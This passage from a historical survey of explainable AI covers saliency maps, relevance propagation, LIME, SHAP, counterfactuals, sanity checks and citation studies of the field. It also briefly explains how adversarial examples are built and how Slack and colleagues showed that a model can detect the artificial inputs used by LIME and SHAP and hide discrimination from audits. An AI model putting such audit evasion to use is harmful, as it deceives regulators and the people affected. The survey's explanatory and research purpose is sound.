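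1. Unpool. If a region contained the values 1, 7, 3 and 2, pooling kept the 7 and discarded its position. The method records the position during the forward run, so it can put the value back in the right place and fill the rest of the region with zeros.
2. Rectify. It replaces any negative values with zero again.
3. Filter. It applies the layer's own filters, flipped, to estimate what the layer below must have contained.

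It repeats these steps down to the pixels. The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph that shows only the structure the unit responded to.

Zeiler and Fergus reconstructed the image patterns that produced the nine strongest activations of each feature map they examined. Second-layer maps responded to corners and edges with particular colours. Third-layer maps responded to printed text and textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer maps to dogs' faces and birds' legs. The fifth layer responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs in many poses. The photographs that most strongly activated one map seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to the grass behind the objects.

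They checked the pictures with a second technique, occlusion, in which they slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. If a ball was still visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". Covering the area that a reconstruction had shown also reduced the activity of the corresponding feature map, which is good evidence that the reconstructions identified the right part of the image. Debrief had explained simulated pilots' decisions in much the same way in 1994.

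Occlusion also showed why individual maps can be misleading. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to writing on the bodywork, but the network's answer depended more on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the answer depended on a dog. The network combined many maps, so the most active one didn't show what the answer depended on.

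### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues also proposed a quicker way to explain a single answer. If a category's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. A deep network's score is much more complicated, but very close to a particular photograph I₀ a weighted sum is a good approximation:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each element of w is the slope of the score with respect to one colour value of one pixel. A saliency map turns these slopes into a grey-scale picture. For each pixel it takes the largest slope among the three colours and ignores the sign:

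M = max over colours of |w|

If a pixel's slopes are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, its saliency is 0.5. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

Simonyan and colleagues acknowledged that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique on earlier kinds of classifier. They also showed that deconvolution is nearly the same calculation as their own, differing only at the rectifying step. There, deconvolution discards values that are negative on the backward pass, while the slope calculation discards values wherever the input to that step was negative on the forward pass.

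To test their maps, Simonyan and colleagues used them to find objects in ImageNet photographs. They extended the most salient areas to neighbouring pixels of similar colour and drew a box around the result. This method had a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network not trained to locate objects, and better than their 50.0% error rate the previous year with a conventional method trained on object positions.

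But finding the object is a doubtful test of an explanation. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map would highlight the snow and fail, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the wolf would pass. The contest shows that the maps contain useful information about where objects are, but not that they describe the network's reasoning, which researchers tested more directly later in the decade.

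Slopes can also fail in a way that simple arithmetic reveals. Take a function of two inputs that adds them and caps the total at 1:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2 and the output is 1. Raising or lowering either input slightly leaves the output at 1. Both slopes are therefore zero, and a saliency map would show neither input as important, even though the output would be 0 without them. In general, once a unit's output has levelled off, its slopes no longer show which inputs produced it. Covering one input at a time also fails here, for the same reason as with the smoke-and-heat alarm.

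### Dividing up the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation tries to avoid this problem by dividing up the output itself. Sebastian Bach, Klaus-Robert Müller and colleagues introduced it in 2015. Müller had also worked on the slope method of 2010. Schwalbe and Finzel list layer-wise relevance propagation among the most prominent explanation methods for deep networks.

The method starts with the network's score for a category and calls all of it relevance. It then passes the relevance back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its total. If unit i has activation xᵢ and connects to unit j with weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes xᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

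Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Suppose that a unit with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 6 and −1, for a total of 5. The inputs get 6/5 × 10 = 12 and −1/5 × 10 = −2, which add up to the original 10. The same holds at every layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the score:

Σ R (pixels) = … = Σ R (last hidden layer) = f(x)

This is the conservation rule. In the capped sum, each input supplied half of the total, so it receives half of the output, or 0.5. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method would give the same answer if revealing an input meant raising it from 0 to 1.

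If a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the basic formula divides by a number close to zero and the scores become huge. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this, but some relevance is then lost at each step.

Conservation is also a weak guarantee of faithfulness. Dividing the score equally among all the pixels would satisfy it without showing which pixels mattered. Relevance propagation can also give different explanations for two networks that always produce the same output for the same inputs. For example, a designer could build the capped sum from ordinary rectifying units as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are 1, the max term is zero, so the whole output comes from the constant 1. Relevance propagation then assigns zero to both inputs, the same misleading answer as the slopes. Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for.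 A developer might want to know how this network reached its answer, including the role of the constant, while a user would probably want the explanation to depend only on the inputs and the result.

### A different question for a different reader

MYCIN's developers had asked which parts of its knowledge it used in a given case. Before developers of a deep network could ask the same question, they had to find out what the network had learned. Erhan and colleagues compared their approach to how neuroscientists study individual neurons in the brain.

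Some critics had rejected neural networks for this reason. Around 2012, a leading computer vision conference turned down a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers then believed that building such a system required a detailed understanding of the task. The ImageNet result showed that developers could build a better system without that understanding, and visualisation offered a way to gain some of it afterwards.

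Zeiler and Fergus wrote that without knowing how and why these networks worked, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. They then looked inside the 2012 network to find out what to improve. Its first-layer filters responded mainly to very fine or very coarse patterns and to little in between. The second layer contained false patterns, because the first-layer filters moved across the photograph in steps of four pixels and missed detail between them. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and halved the step. The new network kept more information and classified photographs more accurately. This is stronger evidence for the practical value of explanation than Davis's demonstration of TEIRESIAS, because Zeiler and Fergus found real faults that nobody had known about, while Davis had planted the fault in his demonstration himself.

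The same paper includes a small experiment on whether the network had learned about parts of objects, although its training labels named only whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs, covered the same part of the face in each, and measured how consistently the fifth layer changed. Covering the left eye scored 0.069 and covering random areas scored 0.107, where lower means more consistent. The network seemed to represent eyes in some way, but five photographs are too few to establish much, and the difference had almost disappeared two layers later.

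Developers had been the first readers of explanations in the 1970s too, when Shortliffe added the RULE command to find bugs. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, Craven and Shavlik were drawing pictures of networks' behaviour for debugging in 1992. But by 2013, explanations were largely no longer meant for the physician or student who had to decide whether to trust a recommendation. Erhan, Zeiler, Simonyan and their co-authors did not test their pictures on such readers in any of these papers. The question of justification had disappeared as well. A saliency map might show that a network relied on a dog's ears, but not why those ears belong to a Pomeranian, just as MYCIN's trace gave no reason for the tetracycline rule.

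### Adversarial examples

In late 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for small changes to photographs that would make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly, and found changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Other networks often misclassified the same altered photographs, even when they had been trained on different data, so the problem was not specific to one set of weights. The finding made it much more urgent to know what networks had learned.

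Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation in 2014 that fits the linear approximation behind saliency maps. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the slopes of a score average 0.01 in size. Changing one value by 0.01 then changes the score by only about 0.0001. But if an attacker raises every value with a positive slope by 0.01 and lowers every value with a negative slope by the same amount, the effects across the photograph's 150,528 values add up to about 15, which may be enough to change the answer. If the changes are random noise of the same size, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.04. This is why a network can cope with ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

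A network that scored very well on test photographs could therefore be relying on something very different from what people see in them. When MYCIN gave a wrong answer, a doctor could read the rule responsible and judge whether it made medical sense. The developer of a deep network could not tell from its accuracy whether it had learned what a dog looks like or had picked up a shortcut.

Szegedy and colleagues also challenged the interpretation of single units. They looked for photographs that strongly activated one unit, then did the same for random combinations of units in the same layer. The photographs for the random combinations seemed to have just as much in common. This suggested that single units were not special and that the meaning lay in the layer as a whole, as one would expect from a distributed representation. The result weakened the case for treating each unit as the network's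 equivalent of a concept, though it did not make the earlier pictures false.

Synthetic images caused a similar difficulty. He and Pugeault (2018), in *Deep saliency*, mention work from 2015 that used evolutionary search and activation maximisation to create patterns that a network confidently but wrongly assigned to a category. If a network classifies both such patterns and recognisable pictures as geese, a recognisable synthetic image shows only part of what the network classifies as a goose. The penalties that make the image recognisable also steer the search away from the strange patterns, which a developer worried about errors would most need to see.

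## 2016 to 2021: a new field with new goals, money and law

Before 2016, most people who studied the inner workings of deep networks had built those networks and wanted to improve them. The audience for explanations grew that year, when the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explaining AI systems to their users, and the European Union adopted a data protection law that seemed to promise explanations to the people such systems are used to judge. *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021), a review of explanation methods for industrial maintenance, reports that interest in the search term "Explainable AI" has risen sharply since 2016.

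### The DARPA programme

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals dated 10 August, describes the problem as partly "the result of AI's success". Early systems could print a trace of their reasoning, but they were expensive, brittle and much less effective than the learned models that replaced them. This is close to the common account, except that DARPA's list of opaque techniques includes support vector machines, random forests and probabilistic models as well as deep networks. DARPA also knew the earlier research, since the call cites papers on MYCIN, Explainable Expert Systems, Debrief and van Lent's infantry game. Beaudouin and colleagues note that Explainable Expert Systems had been part of a DARPA programme.

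DARPA wanted explanations for end users, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to follow up a program's recommendation. It suggested three strategies:

- **Deep explanation.** Change a deep network or its training so that it learns features people can name, or train a second network to describe the first one's decisions in words.
- **Interpretable models.** Learn a model that people can read, such as a rule list, or one that states causes explicitly.
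- **Model induction.** Treat any model as a black box, experiment on it, and work out a simpler model that approximates it.

TREPAN had used model induction in 1996. DARPA also invited methods that would use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This resembles REX and has the same drawback, because a plausible story can hide a fault. In other respects the call revived the aims of Moore and Paris. DARPA asked for a dialogue in which users could question an explanation, and for research on the psychology of explanation, which the computer scientist Tim Miller thought people in the field read too little about.

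The programme started in May 2017 and ran for four years. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe 11 teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, that studied the psychology of explanation. Five of the 11 worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both. The team from Charles River Analytics, for example, looked for where a network represented concepts that users had named. The team then added or removed those concepts and built a causal model of how the output changed.

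The evaluation plan was better than those of the 1980s. Users would do a task with explanations, without them, with partial explanations, and with an ordinary opaque system for comparison. The teams would measure whether users could predict what the system would do, did the task better, and trusted the system when they should. Ye and Johnson had measured only how much explanations increased auditors' acceptance of a system's advice.

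Most of the money went to post-hoc work. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* judges that the programme concentrated on explaining individual decisions of deep models that had already been trained. Meanwhile, researchers set up their own workshops, on human interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016 and on explainable AI at the main international AI conference in 2017. By 2019 Gunning and Aha could list workshops at conferences on machine learning, general AI and human-computer interaction.

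### A right to an explanation?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became law in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as refusing credit. If an organisation relies on a person's consent or on a contract to make such a decision, it must let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the result. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding.

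Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed, because the binding articles required only general information about how a system worked. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information about a system's logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

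The law's wording better supported Wachter and her co-authors, but Selbst and Powles had the stronger argument from its purpose, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely agreed with Selbst and Powles. An automated credit assessment had prevented an Austrian woman from getting a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

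The dispute affected research long before the court settled it. Schwalbe and Finzel write that because of the GDPR, companies and researchers put more emphasis on accountability, and decisions had to make sense to people other than developers and users. MYCIN had given explanations to its builders and to doctors, but not to patients. Someone refused a loan is in a patient's position, and their interests may conflict with those of the model's owner. Beaudouin and colleagues give the examples of a person who wants to know why the authorities chose them for a tax audit and one who wants to challenge a government decision.

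Detecting bias was also a new goal. Anyone reading MYCIN's rules could have found one that mentioned race, but a learned model can use an address as a substitute for race without anyone intending it. A face recognition system may also work badly for some people because its training photographs show mostly white faces. Trust and debugging were already goals for Shortliffe, Davis and their colleagues in the 1970s, though regulators now wanted evidence about both.

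### LIME

The best-known new method began with the old goal of trust. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME can explain a prediction from any classifier. Its explanations can avoid the problem of meaningless inputs because they don't have to use the same inputs as the model. For a photograph, LIME uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For a text, it uses the presence or absence of each word, even if the model turns words into long lists of numbers.

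LIME explains a prediction in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by greying out random patches or deleting random words.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, normally a weighted sum of a few patches or words, to these outputs.

The weights in the sum are the explanation. A large positive weight on a patch means that showing the patch raises the probability of the predicted category. Formally, LIME chooses

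ξ(x) = arg min over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, x is the input, and G is the set of simple models allowed. L measures how badly the simple model g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues used

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ records which parts of the original remain in the copy, D is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. They set Ω to rule out any sum with more than K parts.

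LIME is therefore a surrogate, like TREPAN, but it only has to match the model near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues cite TREPAN and the explanation methods of 2010. They also admit that patches cannot express some reasons. If a model labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone, no single patch is responsible. And if the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the input, no weighted sum will describe it well.

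### Wolves, huskies and newsgroups

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME could reveal that it was bad. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

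Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The effect is large, but the test was easy because the classifier had one glaring fault, and explanations consisting of patches of snow made it hard to miss. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. And because every student saw a bad classifier, the experiment can't show whether the method helps people judge models or just makes them suspicious of all models.

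A second experiment dealt partly with that last problem, using a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers of 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about religion. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored only 88.6% on the messages but 69.0% on the web pages. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at choosing the better version when they saw explanations of both. Other workers improved the original classifier by marking words for removal, in just under 11 minutes over three rounds. This is better evidence than Davis's demonstration of TEIRESIAS that people can use explanations to repair a system.

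### SHAP

LIME's scores depend on how its user sets the weights for closeness, and there is no obviously correct setting. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed avoiding this choice with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that uses the same game-theoretic values that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used in 2010. An earlier version of the paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), presented the idea as an extension of Štrumbelj's work.

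Let F be the set of features, and let v(S) be the prediction the model would make on average if only the features in S were known. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known.

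Take a model that estimates how much a garden and a sea view add to the price of a house, in thousands of pounds. It gives 0 if neither is known, 10 for the garden alone, 20 for the view alone, and 50 for both. With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of ½:

- Garden: ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (50 − 20) = 20
- View: ½ × (20 − 0) + ½ × (50 − 10) = 30

The scores add up to 50, the amount to be explained. Together the two features are worth 20 more than the sum of their separate values, and the formula splits that extra 20 equally.

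LIME can be run on the same four numbers, and its scores depend on how much weight it gives each version of the house. With a weight of 1 for the actual house, ½ for each version missing one feature, and ¼ for the version missing both, the best-fitting sum scores the garden at about 23.3 and the view at about 33.3. That sum predicts 47.8 for the actual house instead of 50.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing feature must score zero (missingness), and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, that feature's score must not fall (consistency). They showed that LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and four other methods produce explanations of the same additive form. They also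 found weights for the copies that make LIME's fitting procedure return Shapley values. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) names the guarantee that the scores add up to the prediction as an advantage over LIME.

The proof shows which additive scores to use, but not that an additive list is a good explanation. If the garden alone were worth 20, the view alone 30 and the two together 50, the scores would be the same as before, 20 and 30. Adding a garden to a house without a view would raise its value by 10 in the earlier example and by 20 in this one, but an owner couldn't tell from SHAP's scores which applied. Researchers in formal logic have since questioned whether Shapley values identify the features a prediction depends on.

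*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing SHAP's values exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general, and SHAP's approximations therefore assume that features are independent. When SHAP fills in unknown features one by one, it can then produce an eight-bedroom house of 30 square metres, much as TREPAN produced cases that never occur. A dishonest owner could exploit this with a model that detects such artificial cases and treats them fairly while discriminating in real ones. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that this works against both LIME and SHAP. This matters a great deal to a regulator who has to rely on explanations from the company it is investigating, though it matters little to a developer debugging her own model.

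### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017 Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed counterfactual explanations, which suit the person affected by a decision better. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the facts that would have changed the decision, such as "You would have received the loan if your debts had been £5,000 instead of £8,000." A program finds one by searching for the input x′ that is closest to the real input x and gets the other answer from the model. Debrief had worked in a similar way.

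A counterfactual explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to reveal it. In its 2025 ruling, the Court of Justice said that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be a sufficient explanation. But one refusal usually has many counterfactuals, and the lender can choose which to give. It could tell an applicant that lower debts would have changed the decision and leave out that a different postcode would also have been enough. For photographs, searching for the nearest counterfactual is essentially the same as searching for an adversarial example, so the result may be a change that nobody can see.

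### The sanity checks

Researchers still lacked a good test for explanations of images. They usually judged saliency maps by eye, as Erhan and colleagues had judged their pictures in 2009. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be misleading, because some maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the network at all.

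They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a lot as its learned weights are replaced. In the second, they trained a new network on data with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

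| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Slopes for the last convolutional layer's feature maps | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Slopes, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | The previous two methods multiplied together | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Slope multiplied by pixel value | Mixed |
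| Integrated gradients | Slopes added up between a blank image and the real one | Mixed |

The saliency map from guided backpropagation still showed the outline of a bird after every weight in the network had been randomized, so someone looking at the map could not have told whether the network had learned anything.

How integrated gradients works helps explain the mixed results. It multiplies each input's distance from a blank starting value by the average slope along the path between them. For the capped sum min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs at 1, the slopes are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input scores 0.5, while a plain saliency map gives each zero. But multiplying by the input also makes the picture's shapes appear in the map. As Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, these maps changed little if they ignored the sign of the scores, but stopped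 resembling the originals almost at once if they kept it.

Critics questioned what failing the test means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures had distorted the results. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a map for a random network may well highlight the digit, which is also what a map for a trained network should highlight. They therefore trained a network on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, which showed that it did depend on training.

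Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that passing can be meaningless too. One measure of similarity between two maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Random noise has a covariance of about zero with everything, so the factor is close to zero and noise gets nearly the best possible score. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after.

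Binder and colleagues then covered parts of photographs to see which maps best identified the areas that affected the output. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient methods that score well on the sanity checks. Müller, a co-author, had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so the team had a stake in the result, but the argument about noise holds regardless. A failed check is best treated as a reason to investigate a method on the task at hand, though it does show that a map's visual appeal is not evidence that the map is faithful.

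### What users gained

DARPA's programme tested explanations on far more people than anyone had before. Turek's July 2021 DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports studies with about 12,700 participants, of whom 1,900 were supervised and the rest worked alone. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, as physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey had said they would. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

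This last finding is the most encouraging because it suggests that explanations can do more than make people agree with a machine, but the presentation doesn't give the size of the effects. One project explained a classifier of chest images by showing radiologists similar cases. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. So they had understood the algorithm, but this doesn't mean it helped them make better diagnoses.

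Explanation methods also helped developers. A team at Berkeley used them to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and raised its accuracy on bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%. Non-experts were harder to help. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants in the programme describe how difficult it was to get people to accept and trust AI and to find reasonable ways to measure whether an explanation had worked.

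### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) that for the most serious decisions, courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use models that are interpretable by design. She warned that explaining an opaque model afterwards was likely to perpetuate bad practice.

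Part of her case concerns faithfulness. If a surrogate agrees with a model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a defendant cannot know whether his case is among them. If it agreed on every case, an institution could use the surrogate and discard the original. She also denied that opaque models are generally more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, she argued, several kinds of model often perform about equally well, and one of them may be simple.

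Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can take in more than 130 pieces of information, and the company keeps the formula secret. A learning program called CORELS produced this rule list from records in Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
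3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, but neither is very good. Each is right in roughly two cases out of three. A defendant can check that the court has his age and record right when it uses the list, whereas a typing error in one of the many entries for COMPAS could change his score without anyone noticing.

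The comparison is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about deep learning, since COMPAS isn't a deep network and is opaque mainly because it is a trade secret. The rule list also has the gap Clancey found in MYCIN, because it gives no reason for treating men of 19 differently from men of 21. But a judge can at least see the rule and object to it.

Rudin had returned to something like the view Davis held in 1980, that builders must plan for explanation from the start. But now a program learned the rules from data, as in the rule induction of the 1980s. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same argument to practitioners. It says that machine learning developed for low-stakes jobs such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, and that most people who use it never try to build an interpretable model.

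The main objections were already in print when Rudin wrote. Ribeiro and colleagues had argued in 2016 that a readable model with five or ten features might suit some areas of medicine but was useless for text, where no ten words are enough. Such models work even less well for photographs, because a rule about a pixel means nothing. Rudin's answer for images was a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its image with parts of training photographs. A person can see which parts matched, but an ordinary deep network still determines what counts as similar.

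The other objection is the loss of accuracy. DARPA had written of an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability and illustrated it with a chart that placed deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", meaning that it plots no measurements. Craven and Shavlik's tests had, however, provided real evidence for a trade-off, because neural networks beat decision trees learned directly from the data even though the inputs were named variables. Those trees came from a program of the early 1990s, and the later methods that Rudin favoured search much more thoroughly for a good short model.

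So developers should measure the trade-off for each problem, and Rudin is right that for bail or medical decisions they should try a readable model before an opaque one. For recognising photographs, nobody in this period had a fully readable model that could compete with a deep network, so in practice developers had to choose between an imperfect explanation and none.

### The methods in 2025 and 2026

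Researchers still use the tests from this period, despite the criticism. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier designed to show how much it relies on each patch of an image, and tests it by randomising its layers, as Adebayo and colleagues proposed. The maps changed a great deal, which the paper takes as a sign that they show what the model actually uses. Given Binder and colleagues' result with noise, the test alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

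Researchers still have no general guarantee that could replace the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that they cannot yet rigorously establish how reliable different saliency methods are, because reliability depends on the combination of method, model and task. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and calls in its subtitle for an "overdue paradigm shift". It cites a work that says the future of human-centred explanation is not post-hoc, which was Rudin's position in 2018.

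## Was the earlier work forgotten? Evidence from citations and from repeated ideas

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals cited papers on MYCIN, and Ribeiro and colleagues cited TREPAN when they introduced LIME, so some of the people who started the new field knew the old one. This is little evidence of what the thousands of researchers who came after them knew. Several studies have tried to find that out by looking at which papers those researchers cite.

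### What XAI papers cite

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) describes a collection of 5,199 papers that ends in December 2022. Jacovi first searched a database for papers whose titles and abstracts contained at least two of 20 terms, such as "explainability", "saliency" and "feature attribution", and found 3,101. He added 766 from reading lists that other researchers had compiled and 1,357 by following citations, then removed 25 that did not belong.

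One of his tables lists the ten computer science papers that XAI papers in computer science cite most. LIME comes first with 1.4% of these citations, and SHAP second with 1.0%. The others include the papers that introduced saliency maps, deconvolution, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. All ten date from 2013 or later, and none is about expert systems or rule extraction.

This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because the ten papers together receive only about 6.5% of the citations. Among the other 93.5%, researchers could have cited dozens of different papers on expert systems without any one of them reaching the 0.4% needed for tenth place.

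These researchers do cite some older work. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, is among the philosophy papers they cite most, though they cite far fewer papers in philosophy than in computer science, so a philosophy paper needs fewer citations to rank highly. XAI papers that the database classes as mathematics often cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 work, the forerunner of SHAP.

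Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, studied the whole pattern of citations instead of the most popular papers. They started from Jacovi's collection and added every paper linked by citation, in either direction, to more than one paper in it. Their network has 20,604 papers, published between 1889 and 2023, and 306,668 citations. They used the citations to sort the papers into research communities and followed 435 of them over time.

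They measured how much knowledge passed between two communities by the probability that one cited the other. If papers on explaining image classifiers hardly ever cite papers on the psychology of explanation, little knowledge has passed from psychology to image classification by this measure.

Cunningham and Greene found limited transfer from the field's foundational topics to its contemporary ones. Research on explanation in computer vision relied mostly on recent work. But they also found a community working on rule extraction that had split off before 2005 and was still present in the network in 2020. This does not prove that the community was thriving, but the systematic review by Ciatto and colleagues confirms that people were still publishing new extraction methods.

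The first finding doesn't directly test whether anyone still used the research on explaining expert systems. By "foundational", Cunningham and Greene mean the areas that were central between 2000 and 2010, which belong to statistics, psychology and computer science. Research on explaining expert systems had already been in decline for years by 2000.

A newer study, *Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026), sorted 3,488 journal articles into 22 groups with similar reference lists. The articles date from 2017 to 2025 and have "XAI" or "explainable AI" in their titles. The largest group, with 475 articles, relies on surveys and the social science of explanation. Others rely on visual explanations of deep networks, ensembles of decision trees, or LIME and SHAP. None of the 22 groups is named after expert systems or rule extraction.

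Aria and colleagues also found that two XAI articles with similar references were hardly more likely than two random ones to share keywords (the correlation was 0.04). Of the 231 possible pairs of groups, 94 used similar vocabulary while citing different works, and only 9 were similar in both vocabulary and citations. Researchers in this field evidently overlook much of their contemporaries' work, so age may have little to do with why a paper from 1991 goes uncited.

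The groups are unstable, so the absence of any one topic is weak evidence. When Aria and colleagues merged different spellings of the same cited work, the new grouping matched the old one only slightly better than chance (an agreement of 0.09, where 0 means chance and 1 means identical).

### The fuzzy-logic researchers

By contrast, Alonso, Castiello and Mencar (2018) found in *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* that about a third of the contributions to XAI came from researchers in fuzzy logic.

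In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "the patient's temperature is high" can be true to a degree, perhaps 0.7 at 38.5 °C, whereas in ordinary logic it is either true or false. A fuzzy system uses such statements in if-then rules that a person can read. The degrees, unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, express how well a vague word fits the facts.

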